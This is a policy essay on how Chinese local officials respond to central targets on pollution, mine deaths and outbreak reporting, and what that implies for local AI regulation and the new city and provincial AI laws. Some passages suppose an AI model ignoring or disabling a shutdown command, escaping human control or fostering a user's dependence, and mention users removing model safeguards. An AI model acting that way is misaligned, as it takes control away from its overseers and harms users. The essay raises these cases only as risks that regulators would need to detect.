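Several studies find that polluting industry has moved to places with looser rules. *Westward movement of new polluting firms in China* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2017) models how the features of each province affected where 31,380 polluting firms founded between 2006 and 2010 chose to locate. Firms' choices shifted from the coastal provinces, which had strict water pollution mandates, towards the west. *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China* (Chen, Kahn and colleagues, 2016) finds that uneven regulation along the Yangtze pushed polluting activity upstream, where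 it could harm more people along the river.

But *Environmental regulation and firm location choice in China* (2016) reports that private, foreign and collectively owned firms were more likely to enter areas with looser regulation between 2003 and 2005, then more likely to enter areas with stricter regulation between 2006 and 2008. Both patterns were stronger in polluting industries. The second period overlaps with the one in which Wu and colleagues found firms moving west. The results may differ because the studies measure strictness differently, or because firms preferred stricter areas within each region even as they moved west overall.

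A company's move also doesn't show that the local government in its new location relaxed enforcement. Wages, land prices and the growth of western cities could attract the same firms. In some cases the government ordered the move. Xu, Dong and colleagues describe how Beijing's efforts to clean its air, which began ahead of the 2008 Olympics, required many suppliers to move to neighbouring areas such as Hebei, where rules were much looser and emissions then rose. The same caution applies to recent figures from CREA. *Why is China's air pollution shifting west?* links worse air in western and southern China partly to the growth of heavy industry there, while such industry has shrunk in the east.

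Beijing created part of the difference in strictness by giving some provinces tougher mandates than others. After 2006, enforcement became stricter on average for the pollutants that Beijing scored, although the differences between places grew. National COD emissions fell by more than the 10 per cent required by 2010, and every province met its target. These results would be very surprising if provinces had been racing each other to the bottom on those pollutants.

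Cities could still have raced to relax enforcement on measures that Beijing did not score. To detect this, researchers would need to show that a city inspects less after a rival does, with both cities' economies held constant. Studies of where firms settle cannot show this. American studies of how states react to each other come closer, but their results are mixed. Cai and colleagues note that Konisky and Woods had earlier found more inspections of polluters in American counties on state borders than in interior ones, the opposite of the neglect they themselves found in China.

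Upstream and downstream provinces can also change the incentive directly by paying each other according to the condition of their shared river. *Combating Cross-Border Externalities* reports that under a Chinese programme of this kind, pollution at the border fell and upstream firms discharged less.

### From factories to AI services

In these studies, local officials enforced costly rules on the pollutants that their superiors measured and near the measurement sites. Leaders with better promotion prospects generally did this more. For AI, this pattern predicts strict enforcement of whatever the central CAC checks itself. If it checks visible labels on the largest apps, provincial offices should make those apps add labels, but they would have little reason to look at smaller services or at metadata that no one reads.

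A monitored spot on a river corresponds to a monitored part of an AI service. A company could make its chatbot cautious on the questions in the official security assessment and neglect its answers to others, much as border provinces cut COD but not mercury. Whether safety improves more broadly depends on how closely the tested behaviour is tied to the rest. Treating wastewater for COD probably also raised dissolved oxygen, but training a model to refuse politically sensitive questions may do nothing to stop it from encouraging a lonely user's dependence.

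AI also differs from pollution in its geography. Smoke and wastewater come from a known place and do the most damage nearby, so residents can complain to the officials responsible. A model service may have its legal address in one city, its engineers in another, its servers in a third and its users everywhere. Nearly every AI company is therefore like a factory in the last county before the border, in that most of the people it could harm live outside the local officials' jurisdiction.

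AI companies may also be easier to attract than paper mills. A developer can open an office elsewhere without rebuilding a plant, though its staff, investors or a subsidy agreement may tie it to a city. If some provincial offices reviewed filings less thoroughly than others, a company could in principle choose where to register, and researchers could check whether new services cluster in provinces that approve filings quickly. A company would gain less from this choice because a central review follows the provincial one.

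Monitoring stations could also measure pollution every day, but no comparable measurement exists for the chance that a model escapes human control. The success of air monitors is therefore more relevant to labels and chatbot answers than to loss of control. Industrial accidents may be the nearest equivalent to loss of control, since they are also rare and often happen out of public view.

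## Accident records after deaths entered officials' evaluations

Workplace safety is the closest precedent for making AI safety count in local leaders' competition for promotion. In the early 2000s, Beijing began to count accidental deaths against officials in their evaluations while still rewarding them for growth. Researchers have since found signs both that workplaces became safer and that officials hid deaths.

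### A limit on deaths

Coal mines were the main reason for the change. They employed less than 4 per cent of China's industrial workers but accounted for more than 45 per cent of industrial deaths. In 2000 their fatality rate was 11 times Russia's and 140 times that of the United States. Township and village governments owned many of the smaller mines, which local governments also inspected.

From 2004 each province had annual ceilings on accidental deaths, with separate ones for categories such as coal mining, transport and fire. Officials who exceeded a ceiling could lose their chance of promotion. In 2005 the State Council added penalties for local officials after serious mine disasters and raised the national work safety agency to ministry rank. The governor of Shanxi had to step down in 2008 after a disaster killed 277 people. Chan and Gao (2012), in *Death versus GDP!*, defend the ceilings,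 or "fatality indicators", as a prudent way to clarify who was responsible for safety.

A ceiling is a fixed standard, much like a veto target, so every province can meet it. But cities also had to report their accidents every quarter, which let their superiors compare one city with another.

### Deaths that stop just below the limit

Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, tested whether provinces falsified their figures to stay under the ceilings. They collected quarterly death counts for 2005 to 2012 from the *People's Daily* newspaper and unpublished records of the work safety agency. Their test rests on a simple ratio:

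reported deaths / ceiling

Fisman and Wang found bunching, with a sharp drop at 1 and far fewer results just over the ceiling than just under it.

They suspected manipulation because accidents depend heavily on luck. Suppose a province expects 400 deaths a year and each happens independently. Chance alone would typically move the total by about 20 either way. Better ventilation in the mines would lower the expected number, but it would not keep the total just under the limit. The drop also appeared only when the data included the fourth quarter, when officials know how close they are to the limit.

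The timing is also consistent with real effort, since a province that had nearly reached its ceiling by October could close mines until January. Local governments seem able to reduce accidents for short periods. *The impact of political cycle* (Nie, Jiang and Wang, 2013) examined monthly mine accidents between 2000 and 2010 and found that accidents and deaths fell significantly during the "two sessions", the annual meetings of each province's legislature and political advisory body. This was apparently because governments cut production, not because the mines became safer. The fall was larger where the vice-governor in charge of safety might get another term.

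Bunching is weaker evidence of false reporting in death counts than in air pollution data, because a province can stop production when it sees its death count rising.

Fisman and Wang also found that reported deaths fell more in provinces that tied city officials' careers to safety. The larger drop could reflect safer workplaces, more false reporting by cities, or both. Fisman told the American Economic Association in an interview that anyone designing such incentives should expect inspectors to respond in both ways.

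### Deaths that rivals can see

One way to separate the two responses is to compare deaths that are easy to hide with deaths that are not. Liu (2023) argues in *Where Are the Missing Dead?* that competing officials have a reason to expose each other's lies, so they report honestly where their rivals can check. A crash on a main road is easier for rivals to check than a death underground, because the crash happens in public and may involve a lorry from another province, while the few witnesses to a death underground mostly work for the mine.

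Liu used 13,350 accident records from July 2000 to the end of 2005, more than half of them from coal mines. Each record gave the date, place, cause and number of deaths. Liu compared provinces that the study counts as affected by the death cap with other provinces, before and after 2004. Reported deaths in the affected provinces fell by 33.8 per cent relative to the others, and accidents fell by 29.4 per cent. None of the decline came from road traffic accidents. The table converts Liu's estimates into percentages, with the approximate margin of error in brackets.

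| Reported deaths | Change, provincial data | Change, city data |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | +61% (−47% to +388%) | +15% (−10% to +47%) |
| All other accidents | −42% (−57% to −24%) | −32% (−43% to −20%) |

The provincial estimate for road deaths is too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as the one in other accidents. The city estimate does rule it out, so it is better evidence for Liu's argument. Monthly data gave weaker results, perhaps because many province-months had no records.

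Even if the difference is real, it may reflect safer mines rather than false reporting. Beijing was overhauling mine inspection in the same years, and safer mines would also have reduced deaths outside road traffic while leaving road deaths unchanged. Liu's test shows where reported deaths fell, but it has no independent count of miners' deaths.

Officials might also have underreported deaths to make serious accidents look smaller. Chinese rules treat an accident with three deaths as more serious than one with two, so an official could gain by leaving out one death. If this were common, recorded two-death accidents should have increased as three-death accidents fell. In Liu's estimates, three-death accidents fell by about 44 per cent. Two-death accidents seem to have fallen too, although that estimate is not statistically significant. Officials may still have left out whole accidents. About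 half of the recorded accidents killed one person, and accidents like these are easier to hide because there are fewer witnesses and relatives to silence.

The records were incomplete in any case. In 2005, the only year both studies cover, Liu's data contained fewer deaths than Fisman and Wang's in every province. Death certificates would be a better check than either dataset, because hospitals gain nothing by helping a mayor stay under the death ceiling.

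### Did cities race to become safer?

If superiors compare cities on safety, a mayor whose rivals have fewer deaths should feel pressure to reduce deaths too. There is anecdotal evidence of such competition. After Shanxi closed many small mines, Sichuan had more small mines than any other province. Sichuan's safety chief spoke of an "unfolding competition on workplace safety", and the province set targets for all its cities.

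Shi and Xi, in *Race to Safety* (2018), looked for this competition among 163 coal-producing cities from 2001 to 2011. In simplified form, their model is

deaths in a city = β × average deaths in the province's other coal cities + city + quarter + provincial trend + other factors + chance

Shi and Xi used log(1 + deaths) so that they could include quarters with no deaths. They estimated β at about 0.37, so when deaths in the other cities were 10 per cent lower, a city's own deaths were nearly 4 per cent lower.

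The link almost disappeared across provincial borders. Among cities within 300 kilometres of each other, β was 0.31 for those in the same province and 0.025 for those in different provinces. Neighbouring mines share geology and coal prices whichever province they are in, so neither can easily explain this difference. The link was also somewhat stronger between cities with similar incomes, whose leaders are more likely to compete for the same posts.

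A provincial order to close mines could explain it, because the order would also stop at the border. Shi and Xi tried to account for this by counting provincial safety decrees and giving each province its own trend. In one version they removed everything that affected all of a province's cities in the same quarter, and β was still 0.33. But when they used the other cities' deaths in the previous quarter, removing those shared effects made the estimate too imprecise to be useful. The estimate became significant again when they counted only cities within 250 kilometres. They accept that they can't rule out every common cause.

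The changes over time fit the competition explanation better. Before the 2005 reforms, a city responded only weakly to other cities' deaths in the previous quarter, with a coefficient of about 0.10. After the reforms, the coefficient was about 0.27. Cities with more deaths than their provincial average responded about four times as strongly as the rest. Deaths in other industries, which received less attention from Beijing and the press, showed no such pattern.

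One result counts against promotion as the motive. Shi and Xi expected the strongest response from Party secretaries aged 54 to 58, who were close to their last chance for promotion, but age made no clear difference. In the studies of river stations and air monitors, by contrast, leaders young enough to be promoted enforced the rules more strictly. Mayors of any age may have feared punishment after a disaster.

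Shi and Xi also checked whether the cities were competing by reporting falsely. Leaving out every fourth quarter, when Fisman and Wang had found the bunching, hardly changed the result. Cities far from the provincial capital, where supervision is harder, did not respond more strongly. But superiors reviewed safety every quarter, so officials had some reason to hide deaths all year. If one mayor reported fewer deaths by hiding them, a rival might have done the same. Shi and Xi concede that where officials both hide deaths and prevent them, the two are hard to tell apart.

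This is the best available evidence that Chinese cities can compete to improve safety. Theory predicts that competition helps when the central government counts, publicises and punishes a harm, as it did here.

### When provinces supervised their own mines

Changes in who inspected the mines may also have contributed to the safety gains. Jia and Nie (2017), in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, studied large state mines. In March 1998, the central government gave provincial governments control of these mines, along with the taxes the mines paid and the power to supervise their safety. It took back safety supervision in February 2001 but left the provinces in charge of management.

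The detailed figures come from an earlier draft, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011), which covers 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005. The death rate averaged about 2.5 per million tonnes of coal over the period, and provincial control raised it by about half that amount. The shift to provincial control happened everywhere at once, so other events of those years, such as the Asian financial crisis, could have contributed to the increase.

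Jia and Nie therefore also compared provinces with one another. They reasoned that a vice-governor in charge of safety who was born in the province could collude with mine managers more easily, because collusion depends on trust. During the three years of provincial control, the death rate was roughly twice as high under native vice-governors as under others, a gap that did not exist before 1998 or after 2001. Similarly, Shi and Xi found that cities with locally born Party secretaries responded only half as strongly as other cities to their neighbours' safety records.

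False reporting is unlikely to explain the rise in the recorded death rate, because provinces could hide deaths more easily when they controlled supervision, which would have lowered the rate. However, the sample is small, and the difference between native and other vice-governors was only borderline significant under a more cautious calculation of the margin of error. Jia and Nie also did not observe any bribes, but inferred collusion from where the vice-governors were born.

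Their study concerns local ties and revenue more than promotion. It also offers another explanation for the later fall in deaths, which is that Beijing took over inspection from the provinces before it set the ceilings. *Evaluating the effect of coal mine safety supervision system policy* (Chen, Xu and Fan, 2015) links the long decline in deaths per tonne to this vertical management of inspectors. Shi and Xi's study can't separate the effect of competition from that of the new inspectors.

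### Safer mines and hidden deaths

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because officials can reduce deaths and hide more of them at the same time. In a hypothetical province, 500 people die in accidents one year and officials report 480. Beijing sets a ceiling of 400. The province closes its worst mines and real deaths fall to 430, but officials report 399. Reported deaths have fallen by 17 per cent and real deaths by 14 per cent, but hidden deaths have risen from 20 to 31. Fisman and Wang would find a suspicious result just below the ceiling, and Shi and Xi would find a city or province catching up with safer rivals. The earlier model of faking also predicts this mix of fewer deaths and more hiding when superiors give safety more weight without improving their checks.

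Officials probably did not invent the whole improvement. The recorded death rate per tonne of coal fell for years, and to hide most of the deaths, officials would have had to conceal many large disasters as well as single deaths. Some did try, as in Nandan County, in the southern region of Guangxi, where local officials helped a mine owner cover up the drowning of 81 miners in July 2001. The cover-up was exposed, along with the 3.21 million yuan in bribes that the county head had taken over the previous two years.

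Accidents remain common. China Labour Bulletin's *Work safety* (2021) describes China as undeniably safer than a decade earlier, but reports an official toll of about 75 work deaths a day in 2020. A disaster at the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi had killed 82 people by 24 May 2026, according to the blog post *China's coal mine dead* (2026).

### Which AI harms resemble a mine accident?

A fatal robotaxi crash is the closest AI equivalent to a mine death. The police record it at a known location, and the victims are usually in the city whose government let the cars operate and can suspend the service. Outsiders also tend to hear about robotaxi failures, as they did after those in Wuhan in 2026. If Beijing set a limit on robotaxi deaths per million kilometres, mayors could compete on it much as they did on mine deaths. They could also meet it in the same crude ways, such as taking the cars off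 the road in December.

Deaths linked to companion apps are harder to assign. If a teenager in Sichuan dies after months of talking to a chatbot from a company in Hangzhou, Sichuan's police will record the death, but perhaps nobody will record the chatbot's part in it. Even if someone does, Beijing would have to decide which province's total should include the death. A limit based on where people die would punish Sichuan for a company it does not supervise, while one based on where the company is registered would give Hangzhou's leaders a reason to dispute the chatbot's role. Liu's argument about rivals could apply here, because Sichuan's officials would have good reason to report the link if the death counted against Hangzhou.

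An AI model released in one city can be misused anywhere, which makes the harm very different from a mine accident. Someone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards and use it for fraud or a cyberattack in another country, and investigators may never learn which model was involved. The harm may also come years later, after the mayor who let the company neglect safety has moved to another post.

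Death limits also work poorly for very rare disasters, because deaths must be frequent enough to show which officials have been careful. Suppose a careful city has a 1 per cent chance each year of hosting a catastrophic AI failure and a careless city has a 3 per cent chance. Over a four-year term, the careful mayor has a 96 per cent chance of a clean record and the careless one has an 89 per cent chance. Superiors who saw two clean records would learn almost nothing about which city was safer. They would have to count warning signs instead, such as a model that ignores a shutdown command in a laboratory. But a mayor could hide these more easily than a death in a mine, because they leave no bodies or bereaved families.

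## Case studies of pandemic reporting

When a new disease appears, local officials have to decide whether to pass on a warning before anyone knows how serious the disease is. Chinese officials faced this decision with SARS in 2002 and 2003 and with COVID-19 in Wuhan. Both times, the country's leaders got the news late or in a distorted form. Local officials would face a similar choice if an AI company in their city reported a worrying failure in its laboratory.

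### SARS in Guangdong and Beijing

The first known SARS patient fell ill in the southern province of Guangdong in mid-November 2002. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), news of the disease at first moved up the hierarchy fairly well. Health workers noticed the disease by mid-December, and experts from the health ministry arrived on 20 January. A week later, investigators sent the provincial health bureau a report marked "top secret". For three days, nobody with the authority to open it was available. The bureau then alerted hospitals, but most of their staff were on holiday for the Chinese New Year.

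Guangdong's officials hid the disease mainly from the public and other provinces, while the ministry knew about it. Because the report was marked secret, the officials could not discuss the disease with health departments elsewhere. When a patient reached a Beijing hospital on 2 March, the doctors there knew little about the disease.

Beijing's city government hid the scale of its SARS outbreak from the Party leadership. The national legislature was about to meet in the capital, and staff at military hospitals had orders not to publicise what they knew. On 2 April the State Council, relying on a health ministry briefing, declared SARS under effective control. A week later *Time* published a retired military surgeon's accusation that the health minister was lying. On 20 April Beijing's official count jumped from 37 cases to 339, and the Party removed the minister and the mayor from their Party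 posts. The government announced another 109 cases in the city the next day, according to WHO's *Update on China* (2003).

The city was responsible for only part of the gap, because the army ran 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals and withheld their figures from the ministry until mid-April. PBS NewsHour's *Beijing Mayor Fired Over Handling of SARS* (2003) reports that senior Party officials accused the mayor of failing to gather information and trace contacts, which suggests negligence as much as deceit.

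### A system for bypassing local officials

In 2004 China introduced an electronic system that let hospitals report infections directly to the national disease control centre, the China CDC. According to a New York Times investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, officers in Beijing could see a case within hours of diagnosis. Doctors could log a disease not on any official list as "pneumonia of unknown etiology" (unknown cause). The system had helped with outbreaks of bird flu, and in July 2019 more than 8,200 officials took part in an online drill.

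But the people entering the cases still depended on local leaders. The political scientist Dali Yang notes that local disease control centres in practice reported to local health commissions and governments. In *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better*, Yang (2026) calls the reporting system a kind of Maginot Line. Hospitals also routinely consulted local health authorities before reporting a troublesome infection, apparently to avoid embarrassing local leaders.

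### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

The table draws on the New York Times investigation, Huang's account in *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*, and Kang's (2021) account in *China Confronts COVID-19*, a collection of Associated Press reports based partly on leaked documents.

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 26–29 December | The doctor Zhang Jixian sees seven patients with unexplained pneumonia and alerts the authorities twice |
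| 30 December | The city health commission tells hospitals to send it their cases and bans unapproved disclosure. Doctors Ai Fen and Li Wenliang warn colleagues, and both later receive reprimands |
| 31 December | The city announces 27 cases and says it has found no clear human-to-human transmission. Beijing sends a first team |
| 1–2 January | The city closes the Huanan seafood market, the suspected source. National television reports the punishment of eight doctors for spreading rumours |
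| 3 January | The city limits the count to patients who visited the market or had close contact with a patient who did |
| 6–10 January | The city's legislature and advisory body meet, and the city stops publishing updates. Beijing sends a second team on 8 January |
| 11–17 January | The province holds its own meetings. From 12 January, hospitals need the provincial health commission's approval to report a case |
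| 13–15 January | Thailand finds a case. The head of the National Health Commission privately warns provinces to prepare for a pandemic |
| 18–19 January | The city announces four new cases, then 17 more. A third central team learns that one patient has infected 14 hospital workers |
| 20 January | The team's leader, Zhong Nanshan, says on national television that the virus spreads between people |
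| 23 January | The government locks down Wuhan, after about five million people have left |

The China CDC's director, Gao Fu, noticed the outbreak on 30 December while scanning group chats, according to Good Authority. The first cases did not appear in the agency's own reporting system until 3 January. That day a district official told a doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital to report cases only after superiors gave notice. On 9 January, according to a Caixin report that Huang cites, provincial authorities deleted two cases that another hospital had submitted. Direct reporting stopped from 10 to 24 January.

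Wuhan's official total on 11 January was 41 cases. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that 1,723 people in the city had developed symptoms by 12 January. Officials may not have hidden the difference, since many people with mild symptoms would not have seen a doctor. The city's claim that no health workers had caught the virus is stronger evidence of concealment. A later study by disease control experts counted seven health workers infected between 1 and 11 January, and one hospital had held a meeting about keeping two staff infections out of the news.

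It is less clear who stopped the information. Internal bulletins show that the China CDC registered no new cases between 5 and 17 January, but Kang could not establish whether local officials had failed to report cases or national officials had failed to record them. China CDC officials say that Wuhan did file cases from 3 to 10 January. There was a similar delay in Shenzhen, hundreds of miles from Wuhan. A team there confirmed on 12 January that six members of one family had the virus, but the city did not record its first case until 19 January.

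### Promotion, blame, law or uncertainty?

The timing of the political meetings is the best evidence that officials were protecting their careers. Wuhan reported no new cases during either the city's or the province's meetings, then announced four the morning after the second meeting ended. But the count would probably have risen then anyway. After the Thai case, the national authorities eased the criteria for confirming infections, and on 16 January they made test kits available to Hubei, Wuhan's province, which had previously had to send samples to Beijing for confirmation. Officials may also have been trying to avoid embarrassment at the meetings rather than competing with other cities for promotion.

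Fear of blame could explain the behaviour of more of the people involved than competition for promotion could, including hospital managers and district officials, who were not competing for the posts a mayor might move up to. It could also explain the behaviour of national officials, who do not compete over regional growth. They waited six days after the private warning of 14 January before telling the public, and more than 3,000 people caught the virus in that time. Ray Yip, a former head of the American disease control agency's China office, said the delay was not unreasonable. Other experts pointed out that a false alarm can damage officials' credibility.

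A simple calculation shows why even an official who expects to be punished for a cover-up might stay silent. Suppose that reporting a suspected outbreak has a certain cost A, in panic, lost trade and angry superiors. Hiding it costs D, but only if the outbreak grows too large to hide, which has probability q. Reporting is the better choice for the official only if

q × D > A, or q > A/D

With invented values of 10 for A and 100 for D, the official stays silent until the chance of a large outbreak exceeds 10 per cent. Doubling the punishment lowers that threshold to 5 per cent. According to the China CDC virologist Shao Yiming, Wuhan's leaders seem to have assumed that the outbreak would fade away as bird flu outbreaks had. If they put the risk at 2 per cent, they would not have reported it even with the doubled punishment.

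Legal limits explain why officials kept quiet in public better than they explain why cases went unreported to Beijing. During SARS, state secrecy rules covered any infectious disease that the health ministry had not yet announced. In 2020 Wuhan's mayor said that a local official could disclose information only with authorisation. The China CDC could not announce an outbreak either, because that power belonged to the National Health Commission, as Echowall explains. But these rules did not require anyone to delete cases from an internal system.

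Officials worsened a genuine scientific uncertainty. CNN's *The Wuhan files* describes leaked provincial documents in which the average time from first symptoms to confirmed diagnosis was 23.3 days, partly because testing was unreliable. The first two central teams found no clear sign of human-to-human transmission, but local officials had not told the second team about infected health workers. Wuhan's counting rule also excluded patients with no known link to the market, who would have been some of the best evidence that the virus was spreading between people.

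The later punishments also do not settle who was responsible. In February the Party sacked its secretaries in Wuhan and Hubei, and by 21 February 620 officials in Wuhan had been penalized, according to *The Lessons and Experiences That Can Be Learned From China*. No senior national official lost a post, which Huang takes as a sign that local officials were largely to blame. An essay in the China Leadership Monitor describes the same pattern as an apparent attempt to deflect blame from the top. It also finds no clear proof that anyone deliberately covered up an outbreak they knew to be deadly and highly contagious.

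Wuhan's delay in reporting probably had several causes that worked together. Peaple (2024), introducing an interview with Yang, lists failed reporting procedures, groupthink among experts and weaknesses in the political system. Wuhan's leaders may also have cared about promotion, but we can't tell from one city whether leaders with less to gain would have reported sooner.

### Mayors' careers and case counts

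Statistical studies that compare many cities mostly measure how officials controlled the virus, not whether they reported it honestly. *The impact of accountability on local officials' behavior in the pandemic prevention* (2022) covers 237 cities from 1 January to 5 May 2020. It assumes that mayors who reached their rank younger have better prospects and so more to lose. It relates mayors' age on reaching that rank to confirmed cases, allowing for population, travel from Wuhan and other differences between cities.

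Cities whose mayors had risen faster had slightly fewer confirmed cases. Becoming mayor a year earlier than the average age of 53 was associated with 0.46 per cent fewer cases. The study could not control for lasting differences between cities, because each mayor's promotion speed stayed the same throughout. Among cities whose mayors had risen at an average speed, however, those in provinces with fast-rising governors had more cases.

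A bigger problem is that local health commissions supplied the case counts. In the study's model, an official's risk of punishment depends on the number of confirmed cases:

chance of punishment = λ × confirmed cases

Here λ is the extra risk from each case. Hiding a case therefore reduces the risk as much as preventing one, unless someone finds out. The ambitious mayors might have controlled the virus better, reported fewer of their cases, or both.

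*Tenure of office, political rotation and the prevention and control* (Huang, Huang and Wu, 2023) found that cities whose leaders had served longer had lower rates of diagnosed COVID-19. The lower rates could reflect better control or less complete diagnosis. *Career incentives of local leaders and crisis response* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that most local leaders were at first reluctant to impose lockdowns because their promotion depended on strong economic figures. This second finding is closer to the choice between growth and safety, but reluctance to close businesses does not show that a leader hid infections.

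Independent estimates could help test for under-reporting, as satellite data did for pollution. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong, for example, estimated that five large Chinese cities had received 71 infected travellers between 1 and 17 January 2020, when no city outside Wuhan had reported a case. If the gap between estimated and reported cases were larger under leaders with better promotion prospects, that would link career incentives to under-reporting.

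### When zero cases became the target

Officials went from doing too little to doing too much once Beijing made controlling the disease an overriding priority, as they had with SARS. By the end of May 2003, superiors had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials for a weak response to SARS. Local governments sealed off villages and university campuses, and until 2 June Shanghai quarantined travellers from badly affected regions for ten days even if they had no symptoms. The Institute of Medicine volume argues that officials felt safer being overzealous than seeming soft. False reporting also continued, and reported cases tended to fall when superiors demanded lower numbers.

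The same pressure lasted much longer under the zero-COVID policy. *China's COVID-19 Control Strategy and Its Impact on the Global Pandemic* describes penalties ranging from warnings to dismissal for officials whose areas failed to contain the virus. Central rules divided communities into low, medium and high risk. Low-risk areas were supposed to quarantine arrivals from riskier places but leave their own residents and businesses alone. But local governments could adjust the thresholds, so some communities with no cases were rated medium or high risk, while others with dozens of cases were not.

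In *Crisis Control in Top-down Bureaucracy*, Gong, Yan and Zhao (2023) tested whether career incentives affected city Party secretaries' decisions about zero-COVID measures in 2021 and 2022. They compared secretaries approaching 58, the usual age limit for promotion, with others whose incentives were weaker. For each additional daily case, averaged over a week, secretaries with strong incentives were 0.727 per cent more likely to impose the measures. If that means percentage points and the effect is constant, the gap would be about 15 points in an outbreak of 20 cases a day. These secretaries also kept the measures in place for longer.

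The extra caution was weaker in richer cities, where closures threatened more economic activity. Gong and colleagues do not consider the ambitious secretaries reckless. Their results fit the studies of river and air monitors, in which leaders with better promotion prospects enforced costly rules more strictly.

Beijing eventually told local governments to stop going further than its rules required. In June 2022 it banned nine practices, including extending travel restrictions beyond medium- and high-risk areas. In November it issued twenty measures that shortened quarantine, limited mass testing and again banned extra local restrictions. Officials called the excesses *cengceng jiama*, "adding more at each level", a phrase they also use for target amplification. Local leaders had little reason to stop while they could still lose their jobs over an outbreak. The central government abandoned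 zero-COVID in December.

In Wuhan, officials could keep the reported case count low by testing few people and counting even fewer as cases. Under zero-COVID, mass testing made infections harder to hide, and a lockdown was an obvious way to show superiors that a city was acting. Fear of blame could therefore lead an official to conceal an outbreak in Wuhan but overreact to one under zero-COVID.

### Early warnings about AI

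An AI incident is most likely to stay hidden if it happens early, has an innocent explanation and would do a lot of damage if announced. Suppose engineers at a city's most valuable AI company see a model disable a shutdown script. The cause might be a badly designed test, and announcing it could scare off investors the mayor has spent years trying to attract. In the earlier calculation, q would look small and A would be large, so both the company and the city would have reason to wait.

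Outsiders would also be less likely to expose an AI failure than an outbreak. The virus reached Thailand, and laboratories outside China could test patients and sequence its genome, but a company may hold the only record of its model's failure.

Regulators would also miss warning signs in the laboratory if they defined incidents as only those failures with confirmed harm, much as Wuhan's rule for counting cases excluded patients with no link to the market. Requiring companies to get city approval before reporting to Beijing would repeat the mistake of 12 January 2020.

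In 2025, China passed public health laws to address some of these problems. They allow the strictest controls on a disease before anyone knows its cause, and strengthen protection for people who report outbreaks. Yang expects China to handle the next outbreak better than it handled Wuhan, but thinks the first uncertain days will remain the hardest because passing on bad news can still be politically risky.

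A target of zero AI incidents could make that problem worse by giving a city reason to suspend harmless services and to avoid investigating what went wrong in its laboratories.

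## What local AI laws, targets and penalty records show

Researchers have much less evidence on AI than on pollution or mines. But local governments have written AI laws and set targets for the industry, and the CAC has published results from its 2026 enforcement campaign.

Shenzhen and Shanghai passed China's first local AI laws in 2022. In 2026, two provinces (Guangdong and Jiangsu) and six cities (Hangzhou, Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi, Xiamen and Guangzhou) were working on their own. All ten are meant to promote AI, but the newer ones contain more safety duties.

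### The laws of 2022

Most of the 73 articles in the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022) concern research, infrastructure, uses of AI, and support such as funding and land. Article 10 requires "inclusive and prudent supervision" that encourages innovation. Article 66 sorts uses of AI by risk. High-risk uses need an advance assessment, while low- and medium-risk uses need only advance disclosure and some follow-up. The law leaves the details of these tiers to later city rules.

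Article 71 requires companies to explain in plain terms any algorithms they sell for public decisions or for commercial uses that affect the public interest. Article 72 bans products that endanger health, discriminate between users or set unfair prices based on their habits. It contains no fines and leaves punishment to national law.

The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2022) followed three weeks later with similar tiers. High-risk products go on a list and face a compliance review. The city also promised to explore sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision and looser rules. It encourages, but does not require, companies to submit test reports for algorithms that affect the public interest.

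Article 65 of the Shanghai law also allows departments to list minor violations that they will not penalise. Officials can criticise or advise the company instead. This may be a sensible use of inspectors' time, but it gives the city a lawful way to be lenient with local companies.

In both Shenzhen and Shanghai, the department responsible for growing the AI industry also has a large part in supervising it. Shenzhen's industry bureau does the daily work of the city's AI ethics committee, which assesses whether companies follow ethical and safety norms. The public can also report violations of those norms to the bureau. In Shanghai, the cyberspace office supervises online content, but the city's economy department oversees the AI sector as a whole.

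Shenzhen's law also shows how the multitask problem can arise. It requires city departments to collect statistics on the AI industry, and the industry bureau to publish an annual report on how well the city has carried out its development plan, but it doesn't require anyone to count violations or accidents.

### What the 2026 laws add

*AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine Outlook (瞭望), compares the new laws. It quotes the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, who says the 2022 laws came before most people had heard of large models and aimed mainly to get the industry started. The article finds more specific safety duties in the new laws.

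Suzhou's law is the furthest along. It has 61 articles and took effect on 1 December, according to Xinhua Daily's *江苏首部人工智能专项地方性法规出台* (2026). Jiangsu's legislature planned a second reading of the provincial bill in November and a final vote in early 2027, according to 扬子晚报's *事关江苏人工智能产业发展，省人大常委会征集意见建议* (2026). For each law, the table gives one safety provision and one provision that helps companies.

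| Place | Status, October 2026 | Safety provision | Provision that helps companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | In force since 2022 | Assessment in advance for high-risk uses | Trials of low-risk products that have no Chinese standard |
| Shanghai | In force since 2022 | Compliance review for listed high-risk products | No penalty for some minor violations |
| Guangdong | Draft | Risk tiers | Measures to expand the market for AI computing |
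| Jiangsu | Draft | Explanations of algorithmic decisions on request | Rewards for opening up more uses of AI |
| Hangzhou | Draft | Checks on whether algorithms are fair and explainable | Liability exemption for open-source data |
| Nanjing | Draft | Chapter on safety | Limited trials where risks are uncertain |
| Suzhou | Passed, in force from 1 December | Chapter on safety | Support for one-person companies |
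| Wuxi | Draft | Duty to prevent illegal output | Chapter on computing power, data and investment |
| Xiamen | Draft | Chapter on safety | Advisers who work on site to plan uses of AI |
| Guangzhou | Draft | Ban on self-driving and medical AI without a way to intervene | Help with filing |

The new laws keep the risk tiers from Shenzhen and Shanghai and base them more explicitly on how people use a system. A national standard for grading these risks is still a draft, and according to China Briefing, the consultation on it runs until September 2027. Until the standard is final, local governments have some freedom to decide what counts as high risk, and a city could use that freedom to spare a local company an assessment.

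Jiangsu's draft has one of the stronger clauses. If an algorithm makes a decision in health care, finance, justice or public administration that may affect someone's rights, the provider must explain the decision in understandable terms when that person asks, and is legally responsible for being able to do so. Hangzhou's draft requires providers to assess whether their algorithms are fair and explainable and to tell users about their limitations. 瞭望 presents these clauses as attempts to cover matters that national rules do not yet treat in detail.

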